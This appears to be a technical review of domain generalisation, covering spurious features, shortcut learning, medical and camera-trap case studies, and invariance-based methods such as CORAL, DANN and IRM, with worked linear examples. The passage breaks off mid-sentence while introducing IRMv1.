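# Domain generalisation under distribution shift: model-based methods and quantile risk minimisation

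## The problem of predicting in domains not seen in training

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a predictor on data from several sources so that it also works on sources not seen in training. A predictor here is any function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and guesses a label, such as the animal in it. The sources may be hospitals, cameras, countries or laboratories. Data from each source has its own peculiarities, and a predictor that relies on them can fail on data from a new source.

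Wildlife monitoring is a standard example. Ecologists use software to sort pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. They want to train the software on their existing cameras and use it on cameras they install later. Light, colour, angle, background, vegetation and the mix of animals all differ from camera to camera. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying differences between training and test data, includes 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, with 182 species as the possible labels. *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation* (2024) tabulates a split in which 243 cameras supply the training images and 48 others supply the test images.

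Camelyon17, a medical dataset in the same collection, contains 455,954 small image patches from slides of lymph-node tissue prepared by five hospitals. The task is to predict whether a patch contains tumour. Hospitals differ in their patients, how they stain the tissue and how they capture the image, and earlier work that Koh and colleagues cite points to staining as the main source of variation. The training data come from three hospitals and the test data from one other. Three hospitals provide very little evidence of how hospitals vary, however many patches each one supplies.

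### Domains, risk and ordinary training

A domain is one source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one camera. (Some papers say "environment".) Formally, domain e is a probability distribution over pairs of an input X and a label Y. A loss function scores each guess, for instance by the squared difference between guess and label, and the risk of a predictor f in domain e is its expected loss there:

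Rᵉ(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) from domain e.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the training data from all domains and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss. The usual justification for ERM is that future data will follow the same distribution as the pool. Benchmark builders often deliberately make this true. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, recall that the original NIST handwriting data came from different writers under different conditions, and that the makers of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits derived from it, shuffled the writers so that the training and test sets would hold similar mixes. This shuffling discards the record of what changed from writer to writer, which a domain generalisation method needs.

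Two related problems are each easier than domain generalisation in one respect. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes domain generalisation from unsupervised domain adaptation, in which the learner has unlabelled data from the test domain during training, such as slides from the new hospital without diagnoses. In domain generalisation, the learner has no data from the new hospital. Under subpopulation shift, which other WILDS datasets cover, every test domain also appears in training and only the proportions change.

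### Covariate shift, concept shift and spurious features

A domain's distribution can be split into how often each input occurs and how the label depends on the input. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) uses this split to distinguish two kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs differs between domains, but the label depends on the input in the same way. In the paper's example of tissue slides, staining changes the colours of the image but not whether the cells are cancerous. Under concept shift, the label's dependence on the input changes, so the same input calls for a different prediction in a different domain. A real task can involve both kinds of shift.

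Whether the relation between image and label changes across domains depends partly on where the labels come from. If people label images by looking at them, and apply the same rule everywhere, the way the label depends on the image should stay the same. Arjovsky and colleagues contrast this with an X-ray labelled from a biopsy. That label records a fact about the patient that the image only reflects, and its relation to the image can differ between domains.

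A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training domains but whose relation to the label changes elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate it with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert, so a network can score well by classifying the landscape, but then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. The correlation is real in the training data, but it is spurious because we shouldn't expect it to hold in future data. Differences between training domains can suggest that a correlation is spurious. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on pasture and 90% do in another's, the link between cows and grass varies by country, which can be seen only if the two countries' data are kept separate.

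### A linear example with one cause and one effect

A small structural causal model makes these notions exact. Such a model is a list of assignments, one per variable. Each assignment computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and an independent noise term, and the causal links form no cycles. Running the assignments in order generates a data point. An intervention replaces one or more assignments, for example by changing a noise level or holding a variable constant. Much of the causal work on domain generalisation treats all domains as interventions on one shared model. On this view, a new camera trap changes the lighting and the mix of species but leaves the rest of the mechanism unchanged.

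The model has two features and a label:

X1 = N1

Y = X1 + NY

X2 = Y + N2

X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. The noise terms N1, NY and N2 are independent with mean zero. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced a version in which the noise in X1 and Y changes between domains. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) instead fix var(N1) = 1 and var(NY) = 2 and let only var(N2), written s, vary between domains.

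Consider a linear predictor aX1 + bX2. Substituting the assignments into its error gives

Y − aX1 − bX2 = (1 − a − b)N1 + (1 − b)NY − bN2.

Because the noise terms are independent, the cross terms vanish when one squares this and takes the expectation. The risk under squared loss is therefore

R = (1 − a − b)² var(N1) + (1 − b)² var(NY) + b² s.

Only the first term contains a, and a = 1 − b sets it to zero whatever the value of s. With the variances above, what remains is

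R = 2(1 − b)² + b² s.

Only b remains to be chosen. With a = 1 − b, the prediction equals X1 + b(X2 − X1). The difference X2 − X1 equals NY + N2, which is a noisy estimate of NY, the part of Y that X1 leaves unexplained. The coefficient b is the weight on this estimate, and s measures how noisy it is. Setting b = 0 gives the causal predictor, which uses only the direct causes of the label.

| Predictor | Risk | s = 1 | s = 4 | s = 10 |
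|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone (b = 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal weights (b = ½) | ½ + s/4 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |
| X2 alone (b = 1) | s | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The causal predictor, with b = 0, has the same mediocre risk in every domain. Equal weights give a lower risk than this when s is below 6 and a higher risk when s is above 6. In general, a positive weight b on the effect beats b = 0 exactly when s is smaller than 4/b − 2, so ordinary training on domains with a small s will put considerable weight on the effect. Whether this is a mistake depends on the values of s in future domains, which the training data alone do not determine.

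The example contains both concept shift and covariate shift. If the noise is Gaussian, the best guess at Y in a known domain is X1 + (2/(2 + s))(X2 − X1). This formula depends on s, so a change in s is a concept shift and X2 is a spurious feature. A change in var(N1) alters the spread of the inputs but not the formula, so it is a pure covariate shift. It doesn't affect the risk of any predictor with a = 1 − b, because that risk doesn't depend on var(N1).

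### ColoredMNIST

ColoredMNIST is an image dataset used in this literature, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from the MNIST digits. They label the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flip each label with probability 0.25 in every domain. The result is the final label that a predictor must match. They then copy the final label into a colour code and flip the code with probability 0.2 in one training domain, 0.1 in the other, and 0.9 in the test domain. Digits with code 1 are red and digits with code 0 are green. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses the dataset, reports 30,000 images in each training domain and 10,000 in the test domain.

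A classifier that identifies the shape perfectly and ignores the colour therefore gets 75% right in every domain. One that uses only the colour gets 80% and 90% right in the two training domains, 85% on the pooled training data, and 10% in the test domain. This closely parallels the linear example, with shape as the cause, the random label flips corresponding to NY, and colour as an effect. Because colour copies the label after the flips, it carries information that shape lacks. The ColoredMNIST test is harsher, however, because its test domain reverses the relation between colour and label, whereas a large s in the linear example only drowns the effect in noise.

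Small changes in how a dataset of coloured digits is built can change the kind of shift. *Invariant Risk Minimization* ties colour to the noisy final label, which produces concept shift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) adds a variant that ties colour to the digit's class instead. Colour and label are still correlated in the training domains, but the label depends on the whole image in the same way in every domain, and colour adds no information about the label once the digit's shape is known. The images in the two datasets look similar, but the two kinds of shift call for different remedies.

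ColoredMNIST is also unusual among the seven image datasets in the test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz assembled in 2020. It is the only one in which they thought the domain affects how images map to labels; in the other six, the domain probably changes only the images. Koh and colleagues argue more broadly that artificial shifts are useful for controlled study but do not generally resemble the shifts that arise in deployment. A method's success on ColoredMNIST is evidence that it can ignore a feature whose relation to the label varies, but only weak evidence that it can handle changes in stains or camera angles.

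### Why every method rests on an assumption

No method can succeed on arbitrary new domains. For any classifier with two possible answers, we can imagine two new domains that contain the same pictures with opposite labels. The share of pictures it gets right in one domain is the share it gets wrong in the other, so its average accuracy over the two is 50%. Training data from other domains cannot rule out either one, however much data there is. In the linear example, a new domain might replace the assignment of Y by Y = −X1 + NY. The causal predictor, which was reliable when only s changed, then has a risk of 6, twice that of always predicting zero.

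*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) summarises a 2010 result on domain adaptation showing that covariate shift, even combined with the existence of one classifier that does well in both training and test domains, does not guarantee good performance in the test domains. The test domains may contain kinds of input that never occurred in training, and the training data do not reveal the stable rule for those inputs. The 2021 paper's own analysis of linear classification therefore adds a condition of support overlap, which means that the values the invariant features take in the test domains must also occur in training. The theory in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) similarly requires the training domains together to cover every value of the causal factors, though how often each value occurs may change.

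Restrictions on the domains can turn impossibility into a count of how many are enough. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) finds that with no restriction on the domains, good performance on the observed ones need not carry over to new ones. If the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution in every domain, linear predictors do generalise, and the number of training domains that suffices grows in proportion to

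|Y|² (d + log(|Y|/δ)) / ε²,

where |Y| is the number of classes, d the dimension of the input, ε the tolerated error and δ the tolerated chance of failure. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the number of domains. Against the three training hospitals of Camelyon17 this is a sobering formula, even allowing for the looseness of such bounds.

Designing a method therefore begins with choosing what to assume. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that an assumption that is too strong will not hold in real problems, even roughly, while one that is too weak yields no meaningful improvement. Three assumptions have each led to a family of methods.

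One assumption is that something stays invariant across domains. In the linear example, it is the assignment Y = X1 + NY, which every domain shares whatever the value of s. If a learner finds the part of the prediction that holds equally well in all training domains, that part may also hold in new ones. This can protect against values of s far outside the training data, but only if the invariance is real. Eastwood and colleagues object that such assumptions are hard to justify and impossible to test when nobody knows what drives the shifts.

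Their alternative is to assume that training and test domains come independently from one distribution over domains. The spread of s among the training domains then indicates which values to expect in new ones, and nobody has to specify what kind of shift will occur. Eastwood and colleagues concede that independence is rarely true in practice, since hospitals share funders and service providers. They propose to make it truer by design, for instance by picking 100 US hospitals at random, training on their data and deploying across the country. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) studies how many domains one must sample before a predictor works on a random new one. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026), which studies learners that see some regions of the input space before others, argues that sampling does not by itself remove the difficulty, because a guarantee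 still needs some structure that ties the observed region to the test region.

The remaining assumption is that one can learn the transformation between domains. Robey and colleagues posit a function G(x, e) that turns an input x into the form it would have in domain e, for example by re-staining a tissue slide in the manner of another hospital. Given such a function, training can require the prediction to stay the same when the stain changes. The domains must also differ only in ways that do not affect the label, a condition that Robey and colleagues acknowledge ColoredMNIST violates. Finally, a G learned from a few hospitals must also work for the stains of hospitals that supplied no data.

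## Why ordinary training relies on features that do not transfer

### ERM in the linear example

Suppose that ERM trains on two domains of the linear example, one with s = 1 and one with s = 3, and has the same amount of data from each. The pooled risk is the average of the two domain risks. The best choice of a is still 1 − b, and averaging 2(1 − b)² + b²s over the two values of s gives

R_pooled = 2(1 − b)² + 2b².

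This is smallest at b = ½, so ERM gives equal weight to the cause X1 and the effect X2. The resulting predictor has a risk of 0.75 in the first domain and 1.25 in the second, lower than the causal predictor's risk of 2 in both. In a new domain with s = 10, the ERM predictor's risk rises to 3, while the causal predictor's is still 2.

ERM correctly minimises the average training risk here. X2 carries information about NY that X1 lacks, and using it halves that risk. More data from the same two domains therefore makes the estimate of b = ½ more precise but does not remove X2 from the predictor. Data from other domains can change b, because the ERM weight is b = 2/(2 + m), where m is the average of s over the training data. Adding a third domain with s = 10 lowers b to 0.3, and the risk in that domain falls to 1.88. But b stays above zero however many domains one adds, and approaches zero only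 if the average of s grows without limit.

This account depends on the noise in the label. If NY had variance v instead of 2, the ERM weight on X2 would be v/(v + m), which goes to zero as v does, because X1 alone would then determine Y. A photograph of a cow is close to this noiseless case, since the animal's shape determines the label and the grass adds no further information. Yet networks rely on backgrounds in such tasks too, and Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) tried to explain why in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

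### Skews in the training data

Nagarajan and colleagues chose to study tasks that should be easy. The stable feature completely determines the label and has the same distribution in every domain. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, such as a green or a yellow background, and is independent of the stable feature once the label is known. The input lists the two features separately, so the classifier does not have to learn to separate them. The theory covers linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the features and predict the label from its sign.

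In the smallest task of this kind, the label y is +1 or −1, the stable feature equals y, and the spurious feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The dataset therefore has only four distinct points. The max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training point, ignores the spurious feature however strong the correlation. Real datasets must therefore have some other property that leads classifiers to use the spurious feature.

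One such thing is the variety of real images. The max-margin classifier is also the classifier with the smallest weights, measured by their Euclidean norm, that give every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that this norm grows with the number of training points, both for MNIST digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They do not prove why this happens, but suspect that larger samples contain more hard cases. Taking the observation as given, they argue as follows:

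1. Split the training data into a majority whose background agrees with the label (cows on grass, camels on sand) and a minority whose background disagrees.
2. Let w_all be the smallest weights on the stable features that classify every point with a margin of 1, and w_min the smallest that do so for the minority alone. The minority has far fewer points, so w_min has a much smaller norm. This gap is the geometric skew.
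3. A classifier can use the stable features alone, which costs the norm of w_all. It can also let the background take care of the majority and add w_min to get the minority right.
4. Combining the background with w_min needs less norm in total, so the max-margin classifier puts weight on the background.

Write r for the norm of w_min divided by the norm of w_all, and let the spurious feature take the values +1 and −1. In its simplified form, their theorem bounds the weight on the spurious feature:

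1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 1/16, the weight is at least ½. Flipping the background then lowers the score by at least 1, which leaves no margin for any point that had only the required margin of 1. When the correlation disappears, the two norms become comparable, r approaches 1, and the upper bound forces the weight towards zero.

A statistical skew arises even in the four-point dataset because training stops after a finite time, and gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the max-margin classifier only in the limit. Initially, all points have roughly the same loss, so the first update follows the average of the label times the input. This update adds 2p − 1 to the spurious weight for every unit it adds to the stable weight, or 0.8 if p = 0.9. Later updates reduce the spurious feature's share, but they shrink as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this share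 declines on the order of 1/ln t after training time t, with a factor that rises with p and is zero when p = ½. At that rate, halving the share requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested the statistical skew separately. They made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. Then they duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Exact duplicates don't change any margins, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced one, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the easy linear tasks, the failure disappears when both skews are removed. They expect deep networks on real data to fail in other ways as well.

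### Shortcuts and easily learned features

The skews explain why a classifier uses a spurious feature alongside a sufficient stable one. Networks can also ignore the stable feature almost entirely. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision rule a shortcut if it works on test data from the training distribution but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

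At least three rules fit those training pictures: the shape, the location and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data singles out shape, the rule people expect, so which rule is learned depends on the learner. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have used the location shortcut. They also argue that making a dataset some orders of magnitude larger does not remove its shortcuts, because a large dataset can have the same systematic biases as a small one.

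*Gradient starvation* is one proposed reason why the feature a network learns fastest crowds out the rest. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed the theory for the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification. Under this loss, an example the network already classifies confidently contributes almost nothing to the gradient. If the network learns to recognise grass quickly, it soon becomes confident about every cow on grass, and those pictures then provide almost no signal for learning the shape of a cow.

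Formally, one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. *Gradient Starvation* proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, in a binary task and for a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its parameters. As a remedy, the paper proposes replacing the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. This penalises confident predictions, so examples that the network already fits using the strong feature continue to influence training.

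In the paper's CelebA test, a network was trained to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the 162,000 training images. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy on average but 40.4% on the worst group, blond men. With the output penalty, average accuracy fell to 91.6% and worst-group accuracy rose to 83.2%, though this version of the penalty required tuning four hyperparameters. On ColoredMNIST, the penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, but with hyperparameters tuned on the test domain. The penalised network had still learned the colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, it was right 9.4% of the time, the same as the ordinary network. But it was much less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

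### Failures measured in hospitals and in the wild

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

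A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai data together had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two sources and 0.815 in Indiana. The higher figure is misleading, because the same network had an AUC of only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. It did better on the mixture because a patient's hospital is itself a good predictor of pneumonia there. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. Much of the apparent drop in Indiana therefore comes from losing this advantage, which had little to do with diagnosing pneumonia.

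A separate network identified the source hospital of more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images, partly from metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture. To test whether a pneumonia network would use the hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall prevalence of pneumonia at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals.

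| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, both training sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network performed on data from the hospitals it was trained on. It is less certain that performance in Indiana suffered, since that dataset contained only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence intervals for its five results overlap. But the gap in performance between the training hospitals and Indiana was statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets and absent for the balanced one. This is strong evidence that the spurious feature, rather than some general difference between hospitals, produced the gap.

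In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 photographs from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. They trained a network on images from ten cameras, then tested it on images taken by the same ten on other days and on images from nine new cameras. It misclassified 19.1% of animal images from the familiar cameras and 41.0% from the new ones. The two test sets had a similar mix of species, so a difference in species probably does not explain the gap.

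Cropping the pictures to the animal, which removes most of the background, lowered the error to 8.1% at familiar cameras and 19.6% at new ones. But the relative gap grew: error was 115% higher at new cameras before cropping and 140% higher after. Cropped images still vary in lighting, viewing angle and camera type, and they still contain a little background. Adding more pictures from the same cameras also helped little. Accuracy on cropped animals at new cameras was 80.6% with a quarter of the available training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues also found little change when they varied the number of training cameras between two and ten, though they expected the gap to narrow with far more than ten.

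Performance can fall even when a model stays at the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report a network for recognising COVID-19 in chest X-rays whose AUC was 0.76 on its original dataset and 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution. Collection of the second dataset ended eleven months later. A change in the patients or the disease could explain the difference, but so could chance in which patients ended up in the training set, so Shenouda and colleagues redrew the training set 200 times. Without such a check, a single comparison between two datasets is weak evidence of a shift.

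### Whether the last layer is at fault

In a deep image classifier, many layers turn an image into a list of numerical features, and a last linear layer weighs these features to choose a label. A network that relies on the background might lack good features of the animal, or it might have them and give them too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, investigated this with Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds in which the birds are pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the standard training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, and the rarest of the four combinations of bird and background has 56 images.

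A separate network was trained with ERM on each of several versions of the data, then tested on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
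| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a mismatched background recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as a network trained only on such images. It had learned the features of the bird, but the background had more influence on its predictions. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore propose freezing all layers but the last and retraining that one on a small set in which every group is equally common. This amounts to logistic regression on the frozen features and takes little computation, but someone must know the spurious feature and collect images in which it no longer predicts the label.

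These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which might explain their good features, but the result largely held without pretraining. In one set of experiments, each image had a simple digit in its top half and a harder picture below, and the digit matched the label perfectly in training. The networks got 0% on the worst group when the halves disagreed. A linear classifier fitted to their frozen features could still identify the harder half accurately when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck. When the correlation in training was 99% instead of 100%, the classifier could identify cars and trucks too. Gradient starvation is defined by the network's response at the output, so it does not establish that the network fails to represent a feature. The network may still represent a feature to which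 it responds weakly, except perhaps when the shortcut is perfect and the stable feature is much harder.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, came to a similar view for domain generalisation proper, where the test domain is new. They trained networks with ERM on the training domains, froze the features, and fitted a last layer using labelled data from the test domain, which they call cheating. This beat the best methods of the time by about 10–15%. It usually performed nearly as well as training the whole network with the same labelled test data, although a gap of about 5% remained in a few domains. Fitting the last layer this way did not ensure good results on features from a pretrained network that had not been further trained with ERM on the training domains, so the number of features alone cannot explain the success.

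In the linear example, the features X1 and X2 are perfect by construction, but ERM still puts too much weight on X2 for a domain with s = 10. Refitting with data from that domain gives a = 5/6 and b = 1/6, with a risk of 1.67, which is better than both ERM and the causal predictor. Without such data, the learner has no basis for choosing these weights. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that a good last layer exists, but finding it without data from the test domain remains the problem. Their method rescales the frozen features of each training domain to a common mean and covariance, then fits one linear classifier. In their tests, it matched or outperformed earlier methods.

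In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) later applied last-layer retraining to medical data. They conclude that it can raise accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Both can be true because reducing the weight on the spurious feature can improve worst-group accuracy considerably, even if the weight does not reach zero.

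### Inputs unlike the training data

A predictor can also fail in a new domain without using any spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues give an example with a single feature x, where the label is positive in every domain whenever x is at least −0.5. In training, the positive examples lie at 2 and 3 and the negative ones at −2 and −3, so the max-margin classifier puts its boundary at 0, halfway between the groups. If the positive examples in a new domain lie at −0.4, the classifier gets all of them wrong, because the training data contained nothing near the true boundary.

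Removing the suspected feature often distinguishes the two kinds of failure. When Zech and colleagues gave both hospitals the same prevalence, the performance gap between home and Indiana almost disappeared, which suggests a spurious feature. Beery and colleagues cropped out most of the background, but the gap between cameras remained, so something else must also contribute to it. The test is harder to apply when several things change at once, as in *WildIng* (2026), which evaluates a wildlife classifier on photographs from the African savanna and the American Southwest, where the vegetation, species and cameras all differ.

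These two failures need different remedies. If a network has learned the shape of a bobcat but gives more weight to the bushes behind it, balanced data or a penalty on features whose relation to the label varies can help. Neither remedy can add a feature that the network never learned. For example, some camera traps photograph animals by infrared light and others with a white flash. A network trained only on flash pictures may not recognise a bobcat in infrared, even if it gives the bushes little weight. It needs training pictures from more kinds of camera, either collected or generated.

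## Objectives that enforce invariance across domains

Ordinary training puts weight on X2 in the linear example because it minimises only average risk. One family of methods also requires some property of the predictor to be the same in every training domain: the distribution of its features, the best classifier on top of those features, or its risk. Applied strictly, each of these requirements leads to the causal predictor when only s changes, but when something else changes they lead to different predictors, some worse than ERM's.

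### Invariant causal prediction

The idea goes back to invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published in 2016 as a method for finding the causes of a variable from data gathered under different conditions. As Arjovsky and colleagues describe it, the method regresses the label on a subset of the input variables, separately in each domain, and compares the residual errors. The subset passes if these errors have the same distribution in every domain. The label's direct causes pass whenever the label depends on them in the same way, with the same noise distribution, in all domains.

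The linear example, with s changing, has four subsets to test:

| Variables in the regression | Variance of the residuals | Same in every domain? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Yes |
| X1 | 2 | Yes |
| X2 | 3s/(3 + s) | No |
| X1 and X2 | 2s/(2 + s) | No |

The method returns only variables that belong to every passing subset. The empty subset passes here, so the method identifies no causes. Adding a training domain with a different var(N1) would change the variance of Y, so the empty subset would fail and the method would return X1. This rule reduces the risk of selecting a false cause, but the resulting predictor can be poor. In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues, the method rejected most variables, including true causes.

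The number of subsets to test doubles with each added variable, so 20 variables give more than a million. Individual pixels are also poor candidates for causes, because an object in the scene causes the label. If var(NY) changes between domains, no subset in the example passes the test, because the residuals of the correct regression also change. The later methods replace the search over subsets with a penalty that a neural network can be trained to minimise.

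### Matching the distribution of features

Φ denotes the layers of a network that turn an image into features, and w denotes the last layer, which turns features into a prediction. If the features of slides from two hospitals have the same distribution, they cannot be used to tell which hospital a slide came from. Two well-known methods based on this idea come from domain adaptation, where they match training data to test data. In domain generalisation, they match the training domains to one another.

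CORAL (correlation alignment), which Sun and Saenko proposed in 2016, compares covariance matrices. It minimises

average risk + λ Σ ‖Cᵢ − Cⱼ‖²,

where Cᵢ is the covariance matrix of the features in domain i, the sum runs over pairs of training domains, and the squared norm adds up the squared differences between entries. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A training step draws a batch of images from each domain, computes the features and their covariance matrices, adds the penalty to the classification loss, and adjusts Φ and w to lower the total.

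DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), from Ganin and colleagues in the same year, uses a second classifier D that guesses the domain from the features. If L_D is the loss of that guess, the objective is

min over Φ and w, max over D, of: average risk − λ L_D.

Each step adjusts D to predict the domain better and w to predict the label better. It also adjusts Φ to make the label easier to predict and the domain harder to predict.

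In the linear example, a feature aX1 + bX2 has variance (a + b)² var(N1) + b²(var(NY) + s). If only s changes, equal variances require b = 0, so only the cause X1 remains. Suppose instead that s stays at 1 while var(N1) is 1 in the first domain and 4 in the second. This pure covariate shift does not harm a predictor with a = 1 − b, and ERM reaches a risk of 0.67 in both domains. But because the variance of the cause now differs between domains, matching variances removes the cause from the feature. It requires a + b = 0, which leaves only multiples of X2 − X1. The best predictor of this form has a risk of 1.67 in the first domain and 4.67 in the second.

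### When label frequencies differ

Feature matching also fails when the domains contain the labels in different proportions. Arjovsky and colleagues consider two domains that differ only in how many examples are positive, with half in one and 90% in the other. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, so do the predictions. A classifier that is perfect in the balanced domain therefore predicts "positive" half the time in both domains, so it must misclassify at least 40% of the examples in the other. The paper says its accuracy there is at most 20%, but the stated frequencies allow up to 60%. ERM works in this case because the rule it learns in one domain holds in the other.

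The argument extends to any classifier on matched features. Its error rates in the two domains add up to at least the difference in label frequency, here 0.4. Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound of this kind in 2019. It exposes a gap in the usual justification for feature matching, a bound from domain adaptation:

test error ≤ training error + distance between feature distributions + λ*.

The last term, λ*, is the lowest total error that a single classifier on these features can have over the two domains. It depends on Φ. In the example, perfect matching reduces the distance to zero but raises λ* to at least 0.4.

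Matching the features separately within each class removes this problem. Arjovsky and colleagues note that it could in principle solve ColoredMNIST, where the shapes within each class are equally common in all domains. It works less well when the mix within a class differs between domains. Suppose that one hospital's tumour patches show mostly large tumours and another's mostly small ones. Class-wise matching then penalises any feature that encodes tumour size, even if the rule for recognising tumours is the same in both hospitals. For a simple model with discrete inputs and noisy labels, Arjovsky and colleagues argue that almost any change in the input frequencies makes class-wise matching rule out every useful representation.

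Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, treat the two changes together. They hold out one domain i and bound its risk by the risk on the remaining domains plus two terms:

Rᵢ ≤ R₋ᵢ + Σ |πᵢ(c) − π₋ᵢ(c)| R₋ᵢ,c + L Σ πᵢ(c) W(Pᵢ,c, P₋ᵢ,c).

Here πᵢ(c) is the frequency of class c in domain i, Pᵢ,c is the distribution of that class's features in the domain, and the subscript −i stands for the remaining domains. R₋ᵢ,c is the risk on class c in those domains. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other, and L limits how fast the loss can change with the features. The sums run over classes.

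Good accuracy on every class limits the middle term even when label frequencies differ between domains, without matching overall feature distributions. For example, if the average loss on each class is 0.05 and the frequencies go from 50/50 to 90/10, this term adds only 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.04. For the last term, Yeom and colleagues add a loss that pulls each image's features towards the average features of its class in other domains and away from those of other classes.

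Their theory gives this loss less support than they claim. They bound the feature mismatch by the sum of the alignment loss, a measure of scatter and the diameter of the feature space. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions can never exceed the diameter of the space they lie in, so the inequality would hold whatever the alignment loss was. The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments, in which they report the best results so far on standard tests and on data with very rare classes.

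### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, lets the distribution of the features change and requires only that one classifier be the best for them everywhere:

minimise Σ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w′∘Φ) over all classifiers w′, in every training domain e.

For squared loss and cross-entropy, this means the average label among examples with a given feature value is the same in every domain where that value occurs. In the linear example, X1 satisfies the constraint because the best weight on X1 alone is 1 for every value of s. The pair (X1, X2) does not, because its best weights depend on s.

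Solving this exactly would require a separate optimisation in every domain each time Φ changes. A natural shortcut is to penalise the distance between w and the best weights in each domain. It fails because of scaling. If Φ shrinks X2 by a factor c, the best weight on it grows like 1/c, so the penalty explodes as X2 fades out and drops to zero only when X2 is gone entirely. The practical version, IRMv1, instead lets Φ stand for the whole predictor, multiplies its output by a dummy number w fixed at 1, and penalises the slope of the risk in w:

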